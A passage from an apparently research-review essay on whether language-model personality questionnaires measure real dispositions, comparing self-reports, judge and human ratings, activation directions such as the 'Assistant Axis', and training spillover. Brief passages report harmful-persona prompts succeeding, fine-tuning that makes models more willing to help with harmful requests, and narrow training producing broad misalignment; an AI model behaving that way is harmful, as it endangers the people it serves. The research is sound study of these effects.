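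Even a clear violation would not prove that judges and self-reports share a bias. People and judges rated replies to the same prompts, and often the same replies. If a model wrote unusually generic answers, both people and judges would mark it down, while its self-report would stay the same. This would raise the 0.59, and therefore the minimum, even if judges and self-reports shared no bias.

Contreras originally reported a stronger result. An earlier version of the analysis recoded the statements by their keying for the original 12 topics but did not align them with the five factors. Contreras therefore averaged some statements that ran in opposite directions within a factor, and formally rejected a single factor based on the resulting scores. With the corrected scores, only the suggestive pattern remained, and a positive correlation for Guardedness disappeared.

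### Controlling for length and formatting

Judges might favour long, well-formatted or enthusiastic replies, and models that write such replies might also describe themselves as responsive. Contreras tested this by removing the part of each score that word count, formatting and exclamation marks could predict, then correlating what remained.

| Responsiveness scores | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
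| Self-report and judges | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Humans and judges | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Self-report and humans | 0.18 | 0.30 |

The link between self-reports and judges grew stronger, so these surface features don't explain it. Contreras suggests that training may have given the models and the judges the same idea of what a helpful assistant sounds like, but has not tested this. Differences in general ability could also explain the link, if more capable models both disagree with more of these statements and write replies that judges find more specific.

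The controls also weaken the case against a single factor. With them, the minimum for self-reports and humans is 0.67 × 0.58 = 0.39 and the observed value is 0.30, so the shortfall falls from 0.14 to 0.09.

### What models recommend when they have to choose

A scale and a rating can disagree because they cover different things. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* by building the behavioural test from the questionnaire items. They turned 155 statements about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness from human questionnaires into statements about giving advice. For example, "When I am upset at someone, I try to put myself in his shoes" became a recommendation that people who are upset at someone try to put themselves in that person's shoes.

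The researchers then generated up to 16 dilemmas from each statement, each with one action that followed the statement and one that went against it. Three people checked every dilemma, and ten others chose the action they preferred. In one dilemma, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland and hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. All ten people chose waiting, while Grok 4's answer was to book.

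Twenty-five models were told to recommend one action in each of 2,262 dilemmas, and each model answered every dilemma 20 times in its own words. A judge model only had to identify which action each reply recommended, and its choice matched the researchers' in all 100 replies they checked. This task leaves much less room for halo effects than grading warmth or caution does.

Taubenfeld and colleagues compared models' self-reports with their recommendations, using only dilemmas on which fewer than 70% of people agreed, so that an obviously right answer would not hide a model's own tendency. All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, but most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. A model's rank on self-reported traits often did not predict its rank on recommendations. Within a single model, stronger agreement with a statement did not reliably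 correspond to advice consistent with it, and for several traits the correlation was negative.

The low self-ratings for impulsiveness fit socially desirable responding, since few people would want an impulsive adviser. But a bias shared by all models can't explain why the rankings failed to match. The models may have varied too little in their advice. Where people were evenly divided, ten models from different families still agreed with one another at least 83% of the time. If models give nearly the same advice, even accurate self-reports can't predict much about how they differ. The researchers graph the relations but don't give correlations, so the result is hard to compare with the 0.09 that Contreras found.

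### Specific questions in the same conversation

Kocielnik and colleagues found much better agreement under different conditions. They argue that broad traits predict particular actions poorly even in people, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. They instead base their approach on the theory of planned behaviour, in which the intention to perform a specific action predicts that action. In people, intentions and actions correlate at about 0.47.

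Eleven models answered questions about a particular policy, such as whether they intended to flip cards carefully in a card game, and then did the task. The researchers varied the temperature, random seed and system prompt. Each of the four tasks had two policies, which were opposites in three of the tasks. For each model, the researchers correlated how strongly it endorsed a policy with how closely its behaviour followed that policy.

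| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting confidence in factual answers | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Holding to or dropping an opinion under pressure | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Taking risks in a card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Sorting words without stereotypes | −0.59 | −0.66 |

Across all the measures for the first three tasks, the average correlation in a shared conversation was 0.40, close to the human figure. For the Big Five, the best average correlation on any of these tasks was 0.07. But the comparison favours the specific questionnaire because it named a policy and the Big Five questionnaire did not. A question about independent judgement can introduce the idea of independence into the conversation, whereas a change of random seed is unlikely to alter a model's general agreeableness.

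The opinion task suggests that the questionnaire changed the behaviour it was supposed to predict. In separate conversations, the models' answers to the questionnaire stayed fairly consistent with those in the shared conversation (0.59), but their behaviour did not (−0.02). Several models almost never gave up their opinion when the questionnaire was in the conversation, and gave it up 75% to 100% of the time when it was not. Only two of the 11 models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive overall correlation between self-reports and behaviour in separate conversations. Giving the models personas made their self-reports more stable but did not restore the correlation.

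The confidence task is the best case for a lasting connection, but Kocielnik and colleagues treat it as provisional. Their method of removing response style does not work for this task because its two policies, keeping confidence calibrated and keeping it stable, are not opposites. That method raised the correlation for the card game from 0.22 to 0.46 and left no relation for the opinion task.

The negative result for word sorting may have arisen even though the models' intentions had no effect on what they did. The models sorted words in much the same stereotyped way whatever the questionnaire asked (a consistency of 0.98 across conversations), and the scoring compares this behaviour with each policy in turn. A model that always sorts by stereotype but endorses unbiased sorting more than quick, intuitive sorting will therefore get a negative correlation.

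### Shared factor or disconnection

The correlations that Contreras found limit how large a factor shared by self-reports and human ratings can be. In the four-part model of a score, the correlation between two channels for the same trait is the trait's share of the variance plus the shared factor's share. The average correlation was 0.09, so a shared factor can account for at most about 9% of the variance, or 15% after correction for noise. A poor match between a scale and its rating statement only slightly weakens this argument, because it would lower the trait's contribution, but a factor that raises scores on everything would still make the two channels agree.

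| Explanation | Expected result | What Contreras found |
|---|---|---|
| One factor in every channel | Self-reports agree with both humans and judges | Averages of 0.09 and 0.13 |
| A factor in self-reports only | Self-report scales correlate with one another but not with ratings | Three of ten correlations are sizeable, all with the sign of agreement bias |
| A factor in self-reports and judge ratings | Self-reports agree with judges more than with humans on most traits | Clear only for Responsiveness |
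| Self-reports disconnected from behaviour | Humans and judges agree, and self-reports match neither | Guardedness and Boldness |

Disconnection and directional response bias within the questionnaire together fit most of these results. Judges and self-reports could still share a narrow bias. A general bias towards assistant-like qualities should also have appeared in Boldness and Guardedness, where self-reports and judges correlate at −0.11.

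One pattern hints at a factor that affects both self-reports and behaviour. Models with higher scores on the three scales that count agreement tended to write longer replies with more exclamation marks, while models with higher scores on the two that count disagreement tended to write shorter replies with fewer. Models that agree with more statements may therefore also write more, and more excitedly. Self-reported Guardedness predicted word count (0.46) better than self-reported Verbosity did (0.12), which is the kind of failure Campbell and Fiske's comparisons are meant to detect. The evidence is weak because the five scales overlap and, with only 25 models, most of the individual correlations could be due to chance.

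## Artefact or real disposition: what the shared factor could be

Correlations between scores can't show whether a shared factor is an artefact of measurement or a real disposition. Models may differ in how they use response scales. A judge's favourable impression of a reply may raise many separate ratings, or a model may describe itself favourably throughout. Or assistant training may have changed some models more than others, so that the same models really are kinder, calmer and more careful. These explanations can all be partly true, but they have different consequences outside the scores.

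| If the shared factor is | Behaviour | Human ratings | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response style | Unrelated to ordinary replies | Unrelated | Differences appear when a model picks an option, but not in ordinary conversation |
| An evaluative impression | Choices and counts don't follow the ratings | Related only if people form the same impression | Differences appear in the judge, or only while a model describes itself |
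| An effect of assistant training | Several approved behaviours vary together | People notice the differences on several traits | Differences appear in ordinary replies and account for the scores |

The existing evidence on self-reports fits the last row poorly. Self-reports barely agreed with human ratings in the Contreras study, and the component that explained 47.1% of the variance across 45 questionnaires came from self-reports alone.

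### The same dispute about human personality

Psychologists have debated whether a shared factor in people's personality scores is an artefact or a real disposition. According to the magazine The Psychologist, Janek Musek gave hundreds of people several personality questionnaires and found that a single factor, the "Big One", explained much of the variation in their Big Five scores. Researchers now call it the general factor of personality. People who score high on it describe themselves as more open, hard-working, sociable, friendly and emotionally stable than average. *A General Factor of Personality (GFP) from two meta-analyses* (Rushton and Irwing, 2008) found that it explained 45% of the reliable variance in one set of data.

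Van der Linden, Dunkel and Wu (2021), in *Is there a Meaningful General Factor of Personality?*, argue that the factor is real and think it reflects social effectiveness or emotional intelligence. Someone who understands emotions and wants to use that knowledge can control their anxiety, get along with others and come across as reliable, which improves their scores on several traits. They also note that the factor predicts job performance, leadership and objectively measured delinquency, which a bias in answering would be unlikely to do.

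Some of the evidence that the general factor is a real disposition is weaker than it looks. Hengartner, van der Linden and Dunkel (2017), in *Establishing the Substantive Interpretation of the GFP*, cite a meta-analysis in which the general factor correlated at 0.88 with trait emotional intelligence but at 0.28 with ability emotional intelligence. Trait emotional intelligence is usually measured by self-report and ability emotional intelligence by tests of skill, so much of the 0.88 could come from using self-reports on both sides. *Using teacher rated sociability and social effectiveness* avoids that problem by comparing teachers' ratings of adolescents with the same people's self-reports as adults. The ratings predicted the general factor in the self-reports, and response biases did not account for the link, but the effects were small.

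The rival view is that the shared factor reflects differences in how favourably people describe themselves. In *The Properties and Utility of Less Evaluative Personality Scales*, a questionnaire with less evaluative wording gave no support for an evaluative factor, while all the other questionnaires had a fairly strong general one. Van der Linden and colleagues reply that neutral wording may also remove real content. A model that treated the factor as personality and one that treated it as evaluation fitted almost equally well, so comparing their fit could not settle the matter.

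Ratings by several informants offer a better test. Anusic, Schimmack and colleagues, in *The nature and structure of correlations among Big Five ratings*, found that halo was mainly unique to each rater. When people rated themselves favourably on everything, others usually did not rate them the same way. The Replication Index blog post *The Evaluative Factor in Self-Ratings of Personality Disorder*, which defends the evaluative reading, adds that the factor predicts people's own ratings of their well-being but not other people's ratings of it.

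Van der Linden and colleagues object that some of these analyses first control for agreement on each of the Big Five, which removes the agreement they are looking for. They prefer to compare each person's overall score in self-ratings with their overall score in ratings by others, and report substantial agreement. But overall scores can agree even if no general trait exists. Suppose five traits are unrelated and each rating has a variance of 1, with 0.5 from the trait, 0.3 from a halo unique to the rater and 0.2 from error. Each rater's total over the five traits then has a variance of 11. The two raters' totals have a covariance of 2.5, all from the five separate traits, so they correlate at 0.23.

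The informative correlation is between different traits rated by different people, such as self-rated agreeableness and a friend's rating of conscientiousness. In the example, this correlation is zero. A general trait would make it positive, but so would a reputation that both raters know about. For mental health, *On the psychometric properties and genomic etiology of the general factor* reports an average correlation of 0.54 between total problem scores from children, parents and teachers. This is not clear evidence of a general trait either, because the totals could correlate simply because raters agree about the separate problems that make them up.

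Average scores don't resolve the dispute either. *Self–Other Agreement in Personality Reports*, a meta-analysis of 33,033 people, found that people's self-ratings were generally no more favourable than other people's ratings of them. This counts against the idea that everyone flatters themselves, but some people could still do so while others rate themselves too harshly.

### A direction for the default assistant

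Researchers can also examine a language model's internals. In *The Assistant Axis* (January 2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues mapped the personas that three open-weight models can adopt: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

The researchers began with 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. For each role they wrote five prompts and combined them with 240 questions, such as "How do you view people who take credit for others' work?" This gave 1,200 replies per role. A judge model marked each reply as fully, partly or not in role. The researchers then averaged the model's activations at a middle layer, separately for the fully and partly in-role replies. Each average is a list of numbers called a role vector. A role could have up to two, and each model had between 377 and 463 in total.

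A principal component analysis of these vectors gave a similar leading component in all three models, with roles such as bard, ghost and leviathan at one end and evaluator, reviewer and consultant at the other. The default assistant was close to the evaluator end, at a distance of 0.03 of the roles' full range. On each of the next nine components, it was 0.27 to 0.50 of the range from the nearest end.

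The leading component explained only part of the variance among role vectors. Explaining 70% required 4 to 19 components, depending on the model. All the persona components together covered only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variation in activations during ordinary chat replies.

For most of their experiments, Lu and colleagues used a simpler direction, which they call the Assistant Axis. It is the average default activation minus the average of the fully role-playing vectors. They tested its effects by steering, or adding a multiple of the direction to the model's activations while it writes. Steering away from the assistant end made models more likely to adopt another identity. When told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, Qwen normally named its developer, but when steered it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Stronger steering often produced mystical or theatrical prose.

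Prompts that assigned a harmful persona succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time without steering, and significantly less often when models were steered towards the assistant end. A gentler intervention only stopped activations from falling below a set point on the axis. In Qwen and Llama, it cut harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four benchmarks.

The axis partly tracks approved character, but it does not match the human general factor. When Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis with 240 traits instead of roles, the leading component separated conscientious, methodical and calm from flippant, mercurial and bitter. Steering base models towards the assistant end also made them describe themselves more often as friendly and kind. However, Gemma mentioned extraverted traits less often and Llama mentioned openness less often, whereas people who score high on the human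 factor are above average on both. Distance from the assistant also does not measure how bad a role is, since angel and demon were about equally far from it but the demon role led to more harmful answers.

### Features and languages

The axis represents assistant-likeness as one quantity. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) looked for its parts in a small model, Gemma 3 4B. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into thousands of features, few of which are active at once. They compared the model acting as the default assistant, playing one of four assigned personas (a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot and a dog), and writing a story with characters.

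A small group of features made the model behave more like the assistant when the researchers amplified them. Some made the model comment on how it would play a character instead of playing it, and others made a persona keep offering help. The table shows how the average activity of these features was divided between settings at three depths of the network. At each depth, the assistant's share and the personas' average share don't add up to the total, because the researchers counted the four personas separately.

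| Depth | Default assistant | Average persona | Story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 26% | 12% | 27% |
| Middle | 30% | 18% | 0% |
| Late | 47% | 15% | 0% |

The personas kept part of the assistant, while story characters lost it in the later layers. If some personas keep more of the assistant than others, that difference can produce a general factor in studies that give one model many personas and correlate their scores. The evidence is limited, because only eight, five and two such features passed the filters at the three depths.

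The direction also depends on the language. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, extracted it from Qwen3-32B in 31 languages. Cosine similarity to the English direction (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, and tended to be higher for languages with more text on the web (a rank correlation of 0.774).

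Noise explains little of the gap for Swahili. Two separate extractions agreed at 0.969 in English and 0.886 in Swahili. Dividing the English–Swahili similarity of 0.378 by the square root of the product of these two figures raises it only to 0.41. The default assistant also lay further from the assistant end of the English axis in languages with less text. Measuring every language with the English axis would therefore mix real differences in the assistant with differences in how well the axis fits.

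### Why the axis does not validate a questionnaire

Steering shows that the Assistant Axis affects behaviour, but differences in questionnaire scores may not measure positions on the axis. They could have other causes, just as handwriting differs among sober people even though alcohol affects it.

Lu and colleagues compared roles within a model, whereas a general factor across questionnaires usually concerns differences between models. All three default assistants were near the same end of their own axes, so the study leaves open whether defaults differ enough to explain much of such a factor. Comparing them is also hard because activations in different models have no common units.

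A model's position also changes during a conversation. In simulated conversations, coding and writing tasks kept models near the assistant end, while emotional conversations and discussions of the model's own nature moved them away. The content of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in position. The position is therefore partly a temporary state, and a questionnaire item about overwhelming emotions could move a model away from the assistant end just before it answers.

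If steering changed questionnaire scores, it could have done so by changing the model's directional bias, its tendency to give approved answers or the trait itself. Researchers could distinguish the last two only by observing the model's behaviour. A convincing study would measure many models' positions during ordinary conversations, then test whether those positions predict self-reports, human ratings and behaviour better than the scores predict one another.

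### Training one trait and measuring the others

Training provides a different test. Suppose researchers reward a model for replies that a judge rates as warm. If this raises a factor shared by all channels, scores should improve on every approved trait and in every channel, including channels not used in training.

Suppose training meant to make a model warmer raises its warmth score by 0.6 standard deviations, and also raises its scores on approved traits that the training did not target, such as caution and calm, by 0.5 on average. If the shared factor affects all traits equally, it accounts for 0.5 of the gain in warmth, and only 0.1 is specific to warmth. Treating the full 0.6 as specific to warmth would overstate the specific effect sixfold. If a developer released several versions of the model with different amounts of this training, their scores for warmth, caution and calm would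 rise together and form a general factor.

The subtraction is valid only if the shared factor affects all the traits equally. If it affects warmth 1.2 times as strongly as the other traits, it explains the whole 0.6. If it affects warmth only 0.6 times as strongly, it explains 0.3, and the other 0.3 is specific to warmth. Researchers can estimate the relative strength by measuring how much warmth rises in training runs that target other traits.

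Comparing which measures improve after training helps identify the shared factor. If only self-reports improve, the model has probably learned a flattering way to answer. If the judge's ratings improve on every trait but human ratings and behavioural measures don't, the model has probably learned to impress the judge. A real disposition should also appear in choices, word counts and ratings by people who don't know which trait the researchers trained.

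### What happened to untargeted traits

*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* comes closest to this design. In October 2026, the researchers reported raising 24 traits one at a time in up to three models: Qwen3.5-9B, its base version and the larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. They used prompts that described the trait, prompts with eight examples, fine-tuning on 50 example answers, and reinforcement learning with a judge's score as the reward. The judge scored each resulting model on all 24 traits.

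In 237 successful runs, the average change in an untargeted trait was about a quarter of the change in the target (a median ratio of 0.27). In the example with warmth, the ratio was 0.83. The measured ratio of 0.27 counts increases and decreases alike, so the average movement towards approved answers can't have been larger and was probably smaller. Most of the effect was therefore specific to the target. But the researchers had removed test questions whose sample answers also differed on several unintended traits, so ordinary trait tests would probably show more spillover.

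A factor analysis of 19 traits gave three factors, which together explained about half the variance:

| Factor | Strongest loadings |
|---|---|
| 1 | Narcissism (0.86), claiming superintelligence (0.85), risk affinity (0.83), power-seeking (0.81) |
| 2 | Agreeableness (0.88), caring about the user (0.83), punitiveness (−0.68) |
| 3 | Honesty and humility (0.92), cooperation (0.78), rule-based ethics (0.75) |

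All three factors were very similar across the three models, with a similarity index of at least 0.92, where 1 is a perfect match. Agreeableness and cooperation are both considered good qualities, but they belong to different factors. A single dimension running from good to bad can't explain why fine-tuning for cooperation lowered agreeableness and care for the user, each by 0.52 standard units, and made models more willing to help with harmful requests.

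Two steps in the analysis could still have hidden a general factor. The researchers first subtracted each elicitation method's average change, which removes any shift that occurs regardless of the target. They then used varimax rotation, which spreads the variance over several uncorrelated factors and tends to break up a general one.

Whatever the target, fine-tuned versions of Qwen3.5-9B tended to care less about the user, refuse fewer harmful requests and claim sentience more often. Across the 24 traits, this average shift, which the researchers had subtracted, correlated at 0.88 with the difference between the original model and its base version, and at 0.72 after they allowed for a general pull towards the middle of the scale. Fine-tuning may partly undo assistant training. If so, assistant training affects many traits together, as the third explanation requires.

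Some of the shift may simply reflect the choice of targets, since the 24 include narcissism, spitefulness and other undesirable traits. When the researchers fine-tuned on answers chosen to express no particular trait, care for the user fell by 0.34 instead of 0.99. Attributing untargeted gains to a shared factor therefore requires this kind of neutral comparison.

In an earlier version of the experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 24 traits separately and recorded how its activations changed on neutral prompts. All 276 pairs of changes pointed partly the same way, and about half the size of each change lay along one common direction. After they removed this direction, traits that were opposed in the behavioural results were no more opposed in the activations than random pairs. The common direction may reflect only fine-tuning itself, whatever the trait, so a large shared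 direction in activations is not necessarily a general disposition.

The main results also rest on a single kind of measurement, a judge's scores of the replies. A second judge's scores correlated at 0.92 with the first's on 1,200 replies, but the two judges could share an impression, and the researchers only spot-checked the scores against human ratings. Without self-reports and systematic human ratings, the study can't distinguish a change in behaviour from a change in how a judge perceives it.

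Other training experiments have also found broad effects. The same study describes work by Betley, Warncke and colleagues in which training models to write insecure code made them misaligned in many unrelated areas. It also cites Chua and colleagues, who found that models induced to claim sentience made related claims about themselves. Training on a narrow target can shift other traits, but how many it shifts, and in which direction, seems to depend on the target.

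### The risk of removing the first component

A researcher who suspects a method factor might subtract the first principal component from every score and analyse what remains. This treats all shared variation as error and may discard useful information. In meta-analytic data reported by Van der Linden and colleagues, extraversion correlated with job performance at 0.15, but at −0.01 after removal of the general factor. If the general factor had been unrelated to performance, removing it should have left the correlation intact or raised it.

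Suppose that 40% of the variance in a score is shared with other scales, 30% is specific to the trait and 30% is error. Some behaviour correlates at 0.50 either with the specific trait or with the shared part. Perfect removal of the shared part has opposite effects in the two cases:

| What the behaviour depends on | Correlation with the score before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| The specific trait; the shared part is response style | 0.27 | 0.35 |
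| The shared part, which is a real disposition | 0.32 | 0 |

The correlations between scales look much the same whether the shared factor is an artefact or a real disposition. Removing the factor, like centring, lowers the remaining correlations. If five scales all correlate equally, removing their first component leaves every pair with a correlation of −0.25, whatever caused the original correlations. With ten scales, it is −0.11. A researcher could mistake these negative correlations for evidence that the traits compete.

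Removing the component should be supported by measures that don't share the suspected bias. The best evidence would be that the cleaned scores predict matching human ratings and behaviour better than the original scores do, in language models that weren't used to find the component. It would also help if the component predicted an independent measure of response bias, such as agreeing with both of two opposed statements, but didn't predict behaviour. Ratings by a judge model are a poor criterion because they may be biased towards the same assistant-like qualities. In *The seductive beauty of latent variable models*, Revelle (2024) similarly complains that psychology researchers often treat general factors as real things without examining their usefulness.

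Researchers who know the source of a bias can correct for that source alone. Correcting for directional bias, for example, leaves flattering answers in the data but also keeps evidence of real good character.
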